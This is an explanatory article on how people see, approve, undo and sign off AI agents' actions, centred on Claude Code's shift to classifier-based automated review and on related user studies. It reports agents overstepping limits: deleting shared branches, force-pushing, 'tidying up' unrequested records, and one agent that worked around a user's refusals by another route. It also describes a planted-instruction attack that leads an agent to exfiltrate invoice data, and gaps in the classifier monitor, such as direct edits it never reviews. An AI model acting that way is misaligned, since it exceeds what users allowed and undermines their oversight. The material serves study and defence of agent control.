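# Visibility, approval and undo in AI-assisted work, and who answers for the result

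## What it means to see, approve, undo and sign off AI work

Some artificial intelligence (AI) tools used in professional work run commands on a computer, edit files, change database records and send messages. Others draft text, such as a reply to a patient, a police report or a legal brief, which a person then edits and signs. In both cases a person keeps some control over the work, but how much depends on what the tool shows, when it pauses for approval, which mistakes people can reverse and what record remains. Responsibility for the result falls on people and organisations, though it is not always obvious which ones.

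### Tools that act and tools that draft

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions through software tools. According to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, an agent differs from a chatbot by working in a self-directed loop, in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs input from a person. A single action in that loop, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email, is a *tool call*.

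A language model receives the user's request, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. It produces text, one or more tool calls, or both. Ordinary software around the model, not the model itself, runs each call and feeds the result back for the model's next step. This loop continues until the model produces a reply with no tool call. Engineers call the surrounding software the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the scaffold through which a model receives context, uses tools and has effects outside itself.

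In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a user asks an agent to fix failing software tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that all three pass. The one-sentence instruction led to four turns of the agent's loop, and a larger job can chain dozens of tool calls.

The harness stands between the request for an action and its execution, so designers can put a check there. A *permission prompt* pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses one action. Under *automated review*, a second AI model or a rule makes that decision instead of the user. A refusal stops the call, but the agent may continue working on the task. In Anthropic's software, the model receives a rejection message as the result of the call and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

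A drafting tool has no such loop, or at least none that reaches the outside world. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, note that a mistake in a dialogue often remains text, while in live software the same mistake can become a deleted file, a leaked secret or an unintended transfer. A wrong dose in a drafted message harms nobody until a doctor sends it. Sending it is the doctor's action, and catching the error depends on how carefully the doctor reads the draft. The two kinds of tool can overlap, since an agent that writes an email and leaves it in the drafts folder is a drafting tool for that step.

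### One task, from plan to record

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to reconcile March's supplier invoices with the company's ledger, correct any wrong entries and email a summary to the finance manager. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) reviewed eleven agents and interviewed eight practitioners to map what such tools can offer their users. Their map includes most of the bookkeeper's opportunities for control.

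Before it acts, an agent may show a plan, such as opening the invoices, matching each to a payment, fixing mismatches and writing a summary. Anthropic's coding tool has a mode in which the user can edit and approve such a plan as a whole. But the model writes the plan before it has opened the invoices, so the plan may not cover what it finds. This happens in Anthropic's own example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding a limit that the agent does not know, and the agent has to stop and ask whether it may look up the policy.

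During the work, the bookkeeper may get permission prompts. A sensible setting would let the agent read invoices without asking but require approval before it changes the ledger or sends mail. The screen may also show progress and have buttons to pause the agent or take over from it. These buttons help only if the bookkeeper is watching.

Permission systems don't necessarily catch *overreach*, which is when an agent does more than the user asked for. An agent that is allowed to edit the ledger can also "tidy up" February's entries without being asked. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than requested while staying within the permissions they had been given.

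When the agent finishes, the bookkeeper can inspect the corrected ledger and the email. They can also read the *activity log*, the account of plans, steps and results that a tool shows its user, which researchers often call a trace. The log can mix text the model wrote about its own work, such as "all forty invoices matched", with a list of calls and their results, which comes from the harness. Developers choose how much of either to display, and Anthropic's documentation allows for programs that show only the final result.

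An *audit trail* is a lasting record of who or what did what and when, kept so that others can examine it. An activity log may not be enough for an auditor who asks why someone changed an invoice entry six months ago, because the tool may not have kept the log or may never have recorded which employee allowed the change. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, goes further and says every outside effect should carry a link back to the records that justified it. If a supplier's price list later turns out to be wrong, the company could then find every payment that relied on it.

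### Three grades of undo

An action is *reversible* if a later action can put everything back as it was. *Revisable by Design* (2026) writes this condition as $\mathrm{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \mathrm{exec}(a) \equiv \mathrm{id}$, which means that carrying out action $a$ and then its inverse $a^{-1}$ has the same effect as doing nothing. The standard example is restoring a file from a saved copy. An action is *compensable* if it has no exact inverse but a further action can bring about an acceptable state, as a refund does after a mistaken payment. It is *irreversible* if no compensation exists or compensating would take prohibitive resources, as when someone sends a password to a stranger who then reads it.

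The scheme comes from the saga pattern in databases, which Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. Designers break a long job into steps and pair each with a compensating step, which the system runs if the job fails partway. *POLAR* (2026) describes how researchers have applied this pattern to agents. SagaLLM, for example, prepares compensating actions when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order on failure.

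*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for an undo to restore the earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. The person or agent restoring it must already have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. For example, a bookkeeper may know exactly what a March figure used to be but lack the right to reopen a closed month.

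Undoing an agent's edit can also erase other people's later work. Waghmare and Sufi ran file-recovery tests in which a second writer changed a file after the agent had edited it. Restoring the whole saved copy brought back the original text but wiped out the second writer's changes. A procedure that merged the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes unresolved.

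Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools used by AI agents. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 in their most severe class, for actions that nobody can reverse. These are draft labels, and they are not very reliable. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample of 148 tools with AI assistance, his label matched the draft on 75 and was more severe on 67. The proportion is therefore rough, but in most of the disagreements he rated the tool as less reversible.

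*Task-State Governance* (2026) lists completed financial settlements among irreversible actions, although some payments can be refunded. It can be right to class a payment as either refundable or irreversible, because a refund depends on the recipient's willingness to return the money and may not repair every consequence. The paper warns against interfaces that create an illusion of complete undo. Its proposed rollback screen marks the effects that the software cannot compensate for and locks the irreversible ones.

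Designers can shift some actions towards the reversible end before anything goes wrong:

- A *checkpoint* is a saved state to which work can return.
- *Staging* holds changes apart from the real files or system until someone accepts them.
- A *soft delete* takes final effect only after a waiting period in which someone can cancel it.

Some researchers build such protection into the file system, but *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offer any means of rollback. Backups also don't help once the summary has reached the wrong inbox with every supplier's bank details attached.

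### Permission and sign-off

The bookkeeper gives permission to send that email in advance, often in a second or two, and the permission covers only that action. *Sign-off* means that a named person formally accepts a piece of work and takes responsibility for it, as the finance manager does when signing the March accounts.

Approving an agent's actions and signing off the result can be completely separate. The bookkeeper may approve thirty tool calls without checking whether the totals are right, and the manager may sign off without having seen a single prompt or knowing that an agent was involved. Neither decision establishes whether a mistake can be undone. With a drafting tool, sign-off is often the only decision a person makes, so it has to provide all the oversight that an agent's plans, prompts and progress screens would provide together.

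### What earlier automation taught

Both decisions rest on human attention, and researchers were studying how it fails long before language models existed. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguished two forms of it. People miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or they follow the machine's advice against other evidence. In one of her experiments, 80 students flew simulated flights, and half the students had an automated aid that failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave wrong advice six times, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew their gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. The aid still improved their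 performance overall, which is partly why the problem is hard to eliminate through design.

In a second experiment, Skitka tried adding a crew member, instructing people to verify, and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen. None of these reduced errors, and teaching people about the bias reduced only the second kind of error. A study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and Heers bears more directly on sign-off. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. The second finding is a correlation from a later analysis of the data, so it cannot show that feeling accountable caused the checking. The study still gives reason to doubt that requiring a signature makes people read what they sign.

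*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention when people are asked to approve many actions, most of them harmless. Earlier research studied it in consent dialogs and security warnings. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed variants of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of a privacy tool and found that the more the dialog looked like a software licence, the more blindly users accepted it. In 2012 Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions*, found that 17 percent of participants paid attention to the permissions screen when installing a phone app, and that 3 percent of those they surveyed could answer three questions about what the permissions meant. Vance et al. (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 102 people for three weeks and told them to reject apps that asked for certain permissions. Participants refused 87 percent of these apps at the start and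 64 percent by the end. They saw fewer than five warnings a day, and an AI agent can ask for that many approvals in minutes.

The design of the warnings made a difference, however. In Vance's study, the final figure was 76 percent for participants whose warnings kept changing in appearance and 55 percent for those who always saw the same one. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites but 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Requiring extra clicks did not reliably deter them. Users also clicked fastest through the most common type of connection error, which is consistent with fatigue.

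Agents add a difficulty that browser warnings mostly lacked. The information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. For example, a prompt to email the finance manager looks harmless even though bank details went into the attachment three steps earlier. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that prompts in coding tools often show a command without its effects on the user's files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in submissions to a US government consultation. Anthropic has since moved some approvals in its coding agent to automated review.

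Four questions therefore apply to any piece of AI-assisted work, whether an AI agent took an action or a professional signed off the work. Could the person see the work itself at the time, or only the tool's description of it? Was their decision about one action, a whole plan, or the finished product? What could anyone still undo, and what would remain afterwards? Who answered for the result?

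## Claude Code: from asking about every action to automated review

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally paused for approval before almost every change by default. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default on several plans. To justify this, it published usage data and the results of an experiment on how well people answer permission prompts.

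### Prompts, rules and bypasses

The original default, now called Manual mode, required approval for every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the March 2026 announcement of automated review, Anthropic described this default as purposefully conservative and acknowledged that users could not start a large task and walk away.

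Users could reduce the number of prompts by choosing "don't ask again" on a prompt or by writing allow rules in a settings file. A narrow rule such as `Bash(npm test)` lets the agent run a project's tests without asking. A broad one such as `Bash(python:*)` covers any command that starts Python. A Python program can delete files or send them over the internet, so this rule permits almost anything.

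Users could also skip all prompts with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option. The first time someone uses it, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host system.

Many people used these shortcuts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic adds that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent had broad rules of the Python kind, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one, and in the second, about a quarter of all users did.

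Anthropic also found that 62 percent of users had at some point skipped prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Automated review therefore replaced human approval in only some sessions, since in many others no one had been approving actions.

Some users had started to build their own substitute. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories for Anthropic, describes a prototype by an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro. It sent each pending action to a small model, which approved routine actions and passed sensitive ones to a person.

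Anthropic released its own version, auto mode, in March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set another default. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions under Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

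Anthropic's current documentation describes six permission modes, which differ mainly in what the agent can do without asking:

| Mode | What normally runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the project and other read-only actions | The user answers a prompt |
| Accept edits | Also edits and simple file commands in the project folder | The user answers a prompt |
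| Plan | Reading and exploring | The agent makes no edits until the user approves its plan |
| Auto | Reading, and most edits in the project folder | A classifier decides |
| Don't ask | Read-only actions and anything the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few, such as deleting the home directory, still need an answer |

### What happens to a tool call under automated review

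In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic engineer John Hughes describes a case from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

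Under automated review, Claude Code first checks such a command against the user's own rules. A deny rule stops it, an ask rule prompts the user, and a narrow allow rule lets it run. Claude Code ignores broad allow rules while automated review is on, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

If no rule applies, Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, with some exceptions, such as edits to files that control Claude Code itself. Anthropic allows edits because developers can review them through version control, the software that keeps a project's history. Deleting branches on a server is neither a read nor an edit, so this command goes to the classifier.

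The classifier is a language model with a long list of actions to block. By default, the list includes changing production systems, mass-deleting data in cloud storage, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's earlier tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, which may contain hostile instructions.

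In the version that Hughes describes, the classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags the command, the model processes the same material again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 percent to 0.4 percent. But on 52 real cases of overreach, it raised the share missed from 6.6 percent to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

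The classifier would block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the action was destructive and irreversible. The agent would receive the reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. The user would get a notification and could approve the deletion from a list of recently blocked actions.

If automated review blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Automated review resumes once the user approves the prompted action. The session count resets only when it triggers a pause. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to prompt. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit, but now it refuses the action and lets the agent keep working.

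In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier failed to block a dangerous action, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

The current documentation requires consent to be specific. Telling the agent "you can force-push" does not lift a block unless the user also names details such as the branch. Users can also state limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will enforce them. But it reads these limits from the conversation at each check, so they can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

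### What the approval rates show

Anthropic reported in March that users approve 93 percent of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97 percent. But users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve prompts by reflex. The rate alone isn't enough to establish this, because most prompts are probably for safe commands. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99 percent of them.

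The rejection rate for plans is better evidence, because it shows that users do push back on some requests. However, users often reject a plan in order to revise it. The on-screen option is "No, keep planning", and the user can then tell the agent what to change. People may also defer to the agent even when they engage with larger decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code. 86 percent of the time, the analysts chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

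### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice dangerous commands. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

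Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester blocked one that the classifier allowed. The other entries in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
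| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than the classifier's 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0 percent to 89.6 percent. The testers blocked about 5 percent of the commands the classifier missed, compared with about 15 percent of those it caught. Some commands may have looked harmless, so both missed them.

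A person might still add something useful to a classifier's review. The testers had to answer a stream of prompts, and someone who saw only a few difficult cases might examine them more closely. But automation bias could make that person less careful if they assumed the classifier had already caught anything serious.

Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue and resembles the one Vance et al. found with app permissions. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because about 83 percent of testers who saw a dangerous command early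 in a session approved it.

There are several reasons for caution about the comparison with the classifier:

- Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that did better. In the same announcement, it reports that Team and Enterprise users of auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests.
- The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. On the other hand, knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful.
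- Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in these sessions. A reviewer that refused everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. The 0.4 percent false-alarm rate from March suggests that this isn't what happened, but it comes from different data.
- The experiment compared the classifier with people answering ordinary prompts. Other researchers have tried changing the wording and timing of requests.

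None of these seems large enough to explain a gap of 75 percentage points on clearly dangerous commands. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about the security of AI tools, found the basic comparison convincing. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which has the same title as Anthropic's post, he agreed that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

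### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible, company-wide harm.

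Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automated review. Anthropic found a lower rate with automated review at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, and ten in each mode caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule out that different flagging rates explain the gap.

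Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when a session involves production infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm. Session length could bias the comparison in the other direction, because automated sessions can run for longer and give the agent more time to do damage.

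The comparison is therefore weak evidence that automated review prevents harm. It does show that serious, unrequested harm occurs in both modes.

### Effects that a prompt does not show

In the tester experiment, the danger was visible in the text of the command, but this isn't always so. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes the files left by an earlier build and then rebuilds the program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project. In one of their two example projects, it removes only a folder of build files, but in the other it removes the source code and the project's history.

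Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode on tasks with hidden effects of this kind. In one, the user asked the agent to run a database migration, and auto mode allowed the command, which also deleted three tables. A person asked to approve the command would have seen the same harmless-looking text. The researchers used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so their results do not show how Anthropic's models perform. But the problem affects any reviewer, human or machine, that reads a command without seeing what it does.

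Their system saves a checkpoint and runs each command first in an isolated container. A reviewing model receives a short report of the effects, and the system then keeps the changes or restores the checkpoint. With the same agent and reviewing model, 6.9 percent of tasks with hidden harm ended in damage, compared with 62.7 percent under auto mode. The system wrongly blocked 2 percent of otherwise identical safe tasks. The method works only for effects that stay inside the container, so the researchers disabled network access.

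Automated review can also miss actions that never reach the classifier. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version on deliberately ambiguous requests, and it let through 81 percent of the unauthorised actions. More than a third of all the changes in the test were direct file edits in the project folder, which skip the classifier. In one example, the classifier blocked a command to cancel someone else's job, but would not have reviewed an edit that removed the same job from a file. Ji and colleagues say their 81 percent isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, because they designed the requests to test the limits of what the user had authorised.

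Anthropic doesn't claim that automated review is better than careful human review. Hughes wrote in March that automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. In August Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The tester experiment is consistent with this advice, since it measured how people typically respond to prompts, not how well an attentive engineer can review a system they know.

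Some of Anthropic's customers also choose to approve the agent's communications themselves. The Nuro engineer switches back to manual approval when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf, and a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Kunsman told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens".

### How practitioners say they decide

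For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, 12 of whom used Claude Code. They then surveyed 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

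Respondents said their attention depends on the request. More than three quarters check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6 percent do so when a request is unexpected. Of the respondents, 61.7 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1 percent said they would never give it full administrative control of a machine. If people do behave this way, a 97 percent approval rate could reflect quick approval of trivial requests and careful review of a few others.

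Most testers in the experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, which gives reason to doubt these accounts. But the two groups are not directly comparable. The practitioners were volunteers, recruited partly through professional contacts and social media, and they were describing their own behaviour at work. They may overestimate how carefully they read, but they also have more at stake than a paid tester.

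One practitioner said in an interview that after he refused several requests from a coding agent, it stopped asking and continued in another way. He could not tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. The same can happen when automated review blocks an action. The researchers recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a user could forbid the agent only from reading a password file, or from doing anything that requires the password.

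They also recommend that prompts show whether and how an action can be undone, and that tools not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may only have been tired or short of time.

Just over half of the practitioners surveyed said they review the result after the agent has finished, and 57.9 percent wanted persistent information or audit logs. Such records become more important under automated review, because users get a notification when the classifier blocks an action but not when it wrongly allows one.

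## Two experiments on how permission is asked

Anthropic's testers answered ordinary permission prompts, so their results don't show whether people would have done better with different ones. Two experiments published in the second half of 2026 varied how an agent asks for permission. One changed what the prompt contained, and the other changed when people decided, by letting some of them set standing rules before the agent started work. In both, participants judged prepared scenarios, and their answers had no effects outside the study.

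### A permitted step that breaks an instruction

In the main example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and then send only the totals to an outside auditor. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions. It follows them and copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

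Nothing in this request looks wrong. The agent may send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But the content of the file breaks the user's instruction, and that content depends on something the agent did several steps earlier. Even a user who remembers the instruction can't apply it without knowing where the file came from.

The researchers call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier events. They contrast it with a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, where the request itself contains the evidence. Highlighting the recipient's name would help a reviewer catch the prohibited transfer but not the problem with the invoices.

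Their alternative to the usual prompt is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It follows four design principles:

- Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory.
- Bind the approval to the exact action. The screen shows the tool, file and recipient that the software recorded, instead of the agent's description of them. If any of these changes after the review, the software checks again.
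- Compose the consequence. One statement combines the pending action with the earlier steps that bear on it.
- Keep every claim checkable. The statement links to the recorded events behind it, and gaps in the evidence appear as gaps.

Just above the buttons, the reviewer in the invoice case reads that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The statement doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the quoted instruction.

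### What each addition to the screen achieved

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. The first screen had only a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third also had the user's original instruction and a full chronological log of earlier events. The fourth was the ledger, with the same facts as the third rearranged around the consequence.

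Each volunteer judged 12 requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Half of the requests were unsafe, meaning that they broke the user's restrictions. This made 960 decisions in total:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
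| With exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| With instruction and log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Between the first screen and the last, approvals of unsafe requests fell by 37, while approvals of harmless ones fell by 7. People mostly became better at telling the two apart, rather than refusing more requests of both kinds.

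Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which reduced unsafe approvals from 55.0 to 32.5 percent. The step from the log to the ledger changes only how the facts are arranged, so it tests the researchers' main idea, but the evidence that it helps is much weaker. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. These data are consistent with either a large benefit or no effect.

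The interval is wide because the study was small. The raw gap is ten approvals, 29 against 39, and the 120 unsafe decisions for each screen came from 20 people. Someone who approves one unsafe request without thinking will probably approve others, so six decisions by one person provide less information than six by different people. Two inattentive volunteers in the log group could explain much of the gap. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, which they describe as exploratory.

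The evidence that the ledger saves time compared with the log is slightly firmer. The estimated saving is 5.4 seconds per decision, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

The ledger didn't help with the hardest cases. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. The researchers suspect that a single statement is too compressed to convey a consequence that passes through several files, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead.

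At the median speeds, 100 requests would take a reader about 27 minutes with the short description, 55 minutes with the ledger and 64 minutes with the log.

Whether the extra 28 minutes are worth it depends on how many of the requests are unsafe. Suppose one request in a hundred is unsafe and people respond as they did in the study. The ledger would lower the chance of approving the unsafe request from 55 to 24 percent. The user would also refuse about 14 of the 99 harmless requests, compared with 8 under the short description. This might be acceptable for emails containing customers' bank details, but few people would put up with it for routine file edits.

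Even this estimate probably overstates how well the ledger works. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, so they had good reason to keep reading the statement. Someone who sees one unsafe request a month may learn to skip it, as people learned to skip browser warnings. The design therefore makes most sense for a small number of requests, especially those for actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending an email to the auditor.

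### Where the consequence statement comes from

In the experiment, the researchers made sure every consequence statement was correct. In real use, software would have to work out each consequence. The researchers built a monitor that records each tool call and its effects and ignores the agent's own account of what it did.

The monitor keeps track of where each file came from. If the agent writes a file $z'$ after reading sources $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the monitor applies the rule

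$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

where $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the recorded ancestry of $z$. The new file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it, whether or not the agent actually copied anything from a particular source. This prevents sensitive ancestry from silently disappearing. But a legitimate file of totals also descends from the raw invoices, so the monitor has to consider how the agent derived the file as well. It then gives one of three verdicts: allowed, violation, or unknown if the record is incomplete.

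On 120 prepared violations, the monitor caught 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. On 120 harmless requests, it raised 5 false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. With a complete history, it caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations, but without a history it caught only 16.

The researchers also let the monitor block actions without involving a person. In 120 runs containing an attack, this cut the number with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. Both agents used small, older models, and the monitor had a complete record. When some of the record was missing and the monitor blocked every unknown, agents completed only 76.7 percent of harmless tasks.

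These results suggest having software block clear violations and people judge the cases it can't resolve, which is similar to what the researchers propose. People would also have fewer long screens to read.

A wrong consequence statement could do more damage than a bare prompt, because it gives the reviewer a reason to stop checking. No participant saw one, so the experiment can't show whether people would open the linked events and notice the mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives some reason for concern, because clearer activity logs in that study helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not more accurate.

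Information about consequences can help a machine reviewer too. Wu and colleagues built a system that runs commands in a container before approving them. They found that reviewers working from text alone blocked both dangerous commands and harmless copies of them. Showing the reviewer predicted effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while showing it the observed effects reduced both. The system's reports are about 99 percent shorter than the raw record of what the command did and, like the ledger, include only the few events that matter.

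### Standing rules and the popularity of "ask"

Having people set permissions in advance can also spare them repeated prompts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 US residents who did not work in software. The participants supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of sorting email in the morning, getting to the airport in the afternoon and wrapping up travel plans in the evening.

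The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with budgeting. The prompts described every action in plain language.

Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In the second, which had 44 people, an AI model let 8 of the actions run and referred the other 10 to the person. In the third, 35 people began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

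Rules made before the work begins might seem likely to protect people better than quick answers to prompts. In this experiment, they did worse:

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach actions blocked | Mean time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 142 of 238 (59.7%) | 142 s |
| Automated review, with referral to the user | 10.0 | 166 of 308 (53.9%) | 120 s |
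| Standing rules | 10.9 | 97 of 245 (39.6%) | 129 s, including setup |

After adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated review group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time, though setup would matter less over a longer period.

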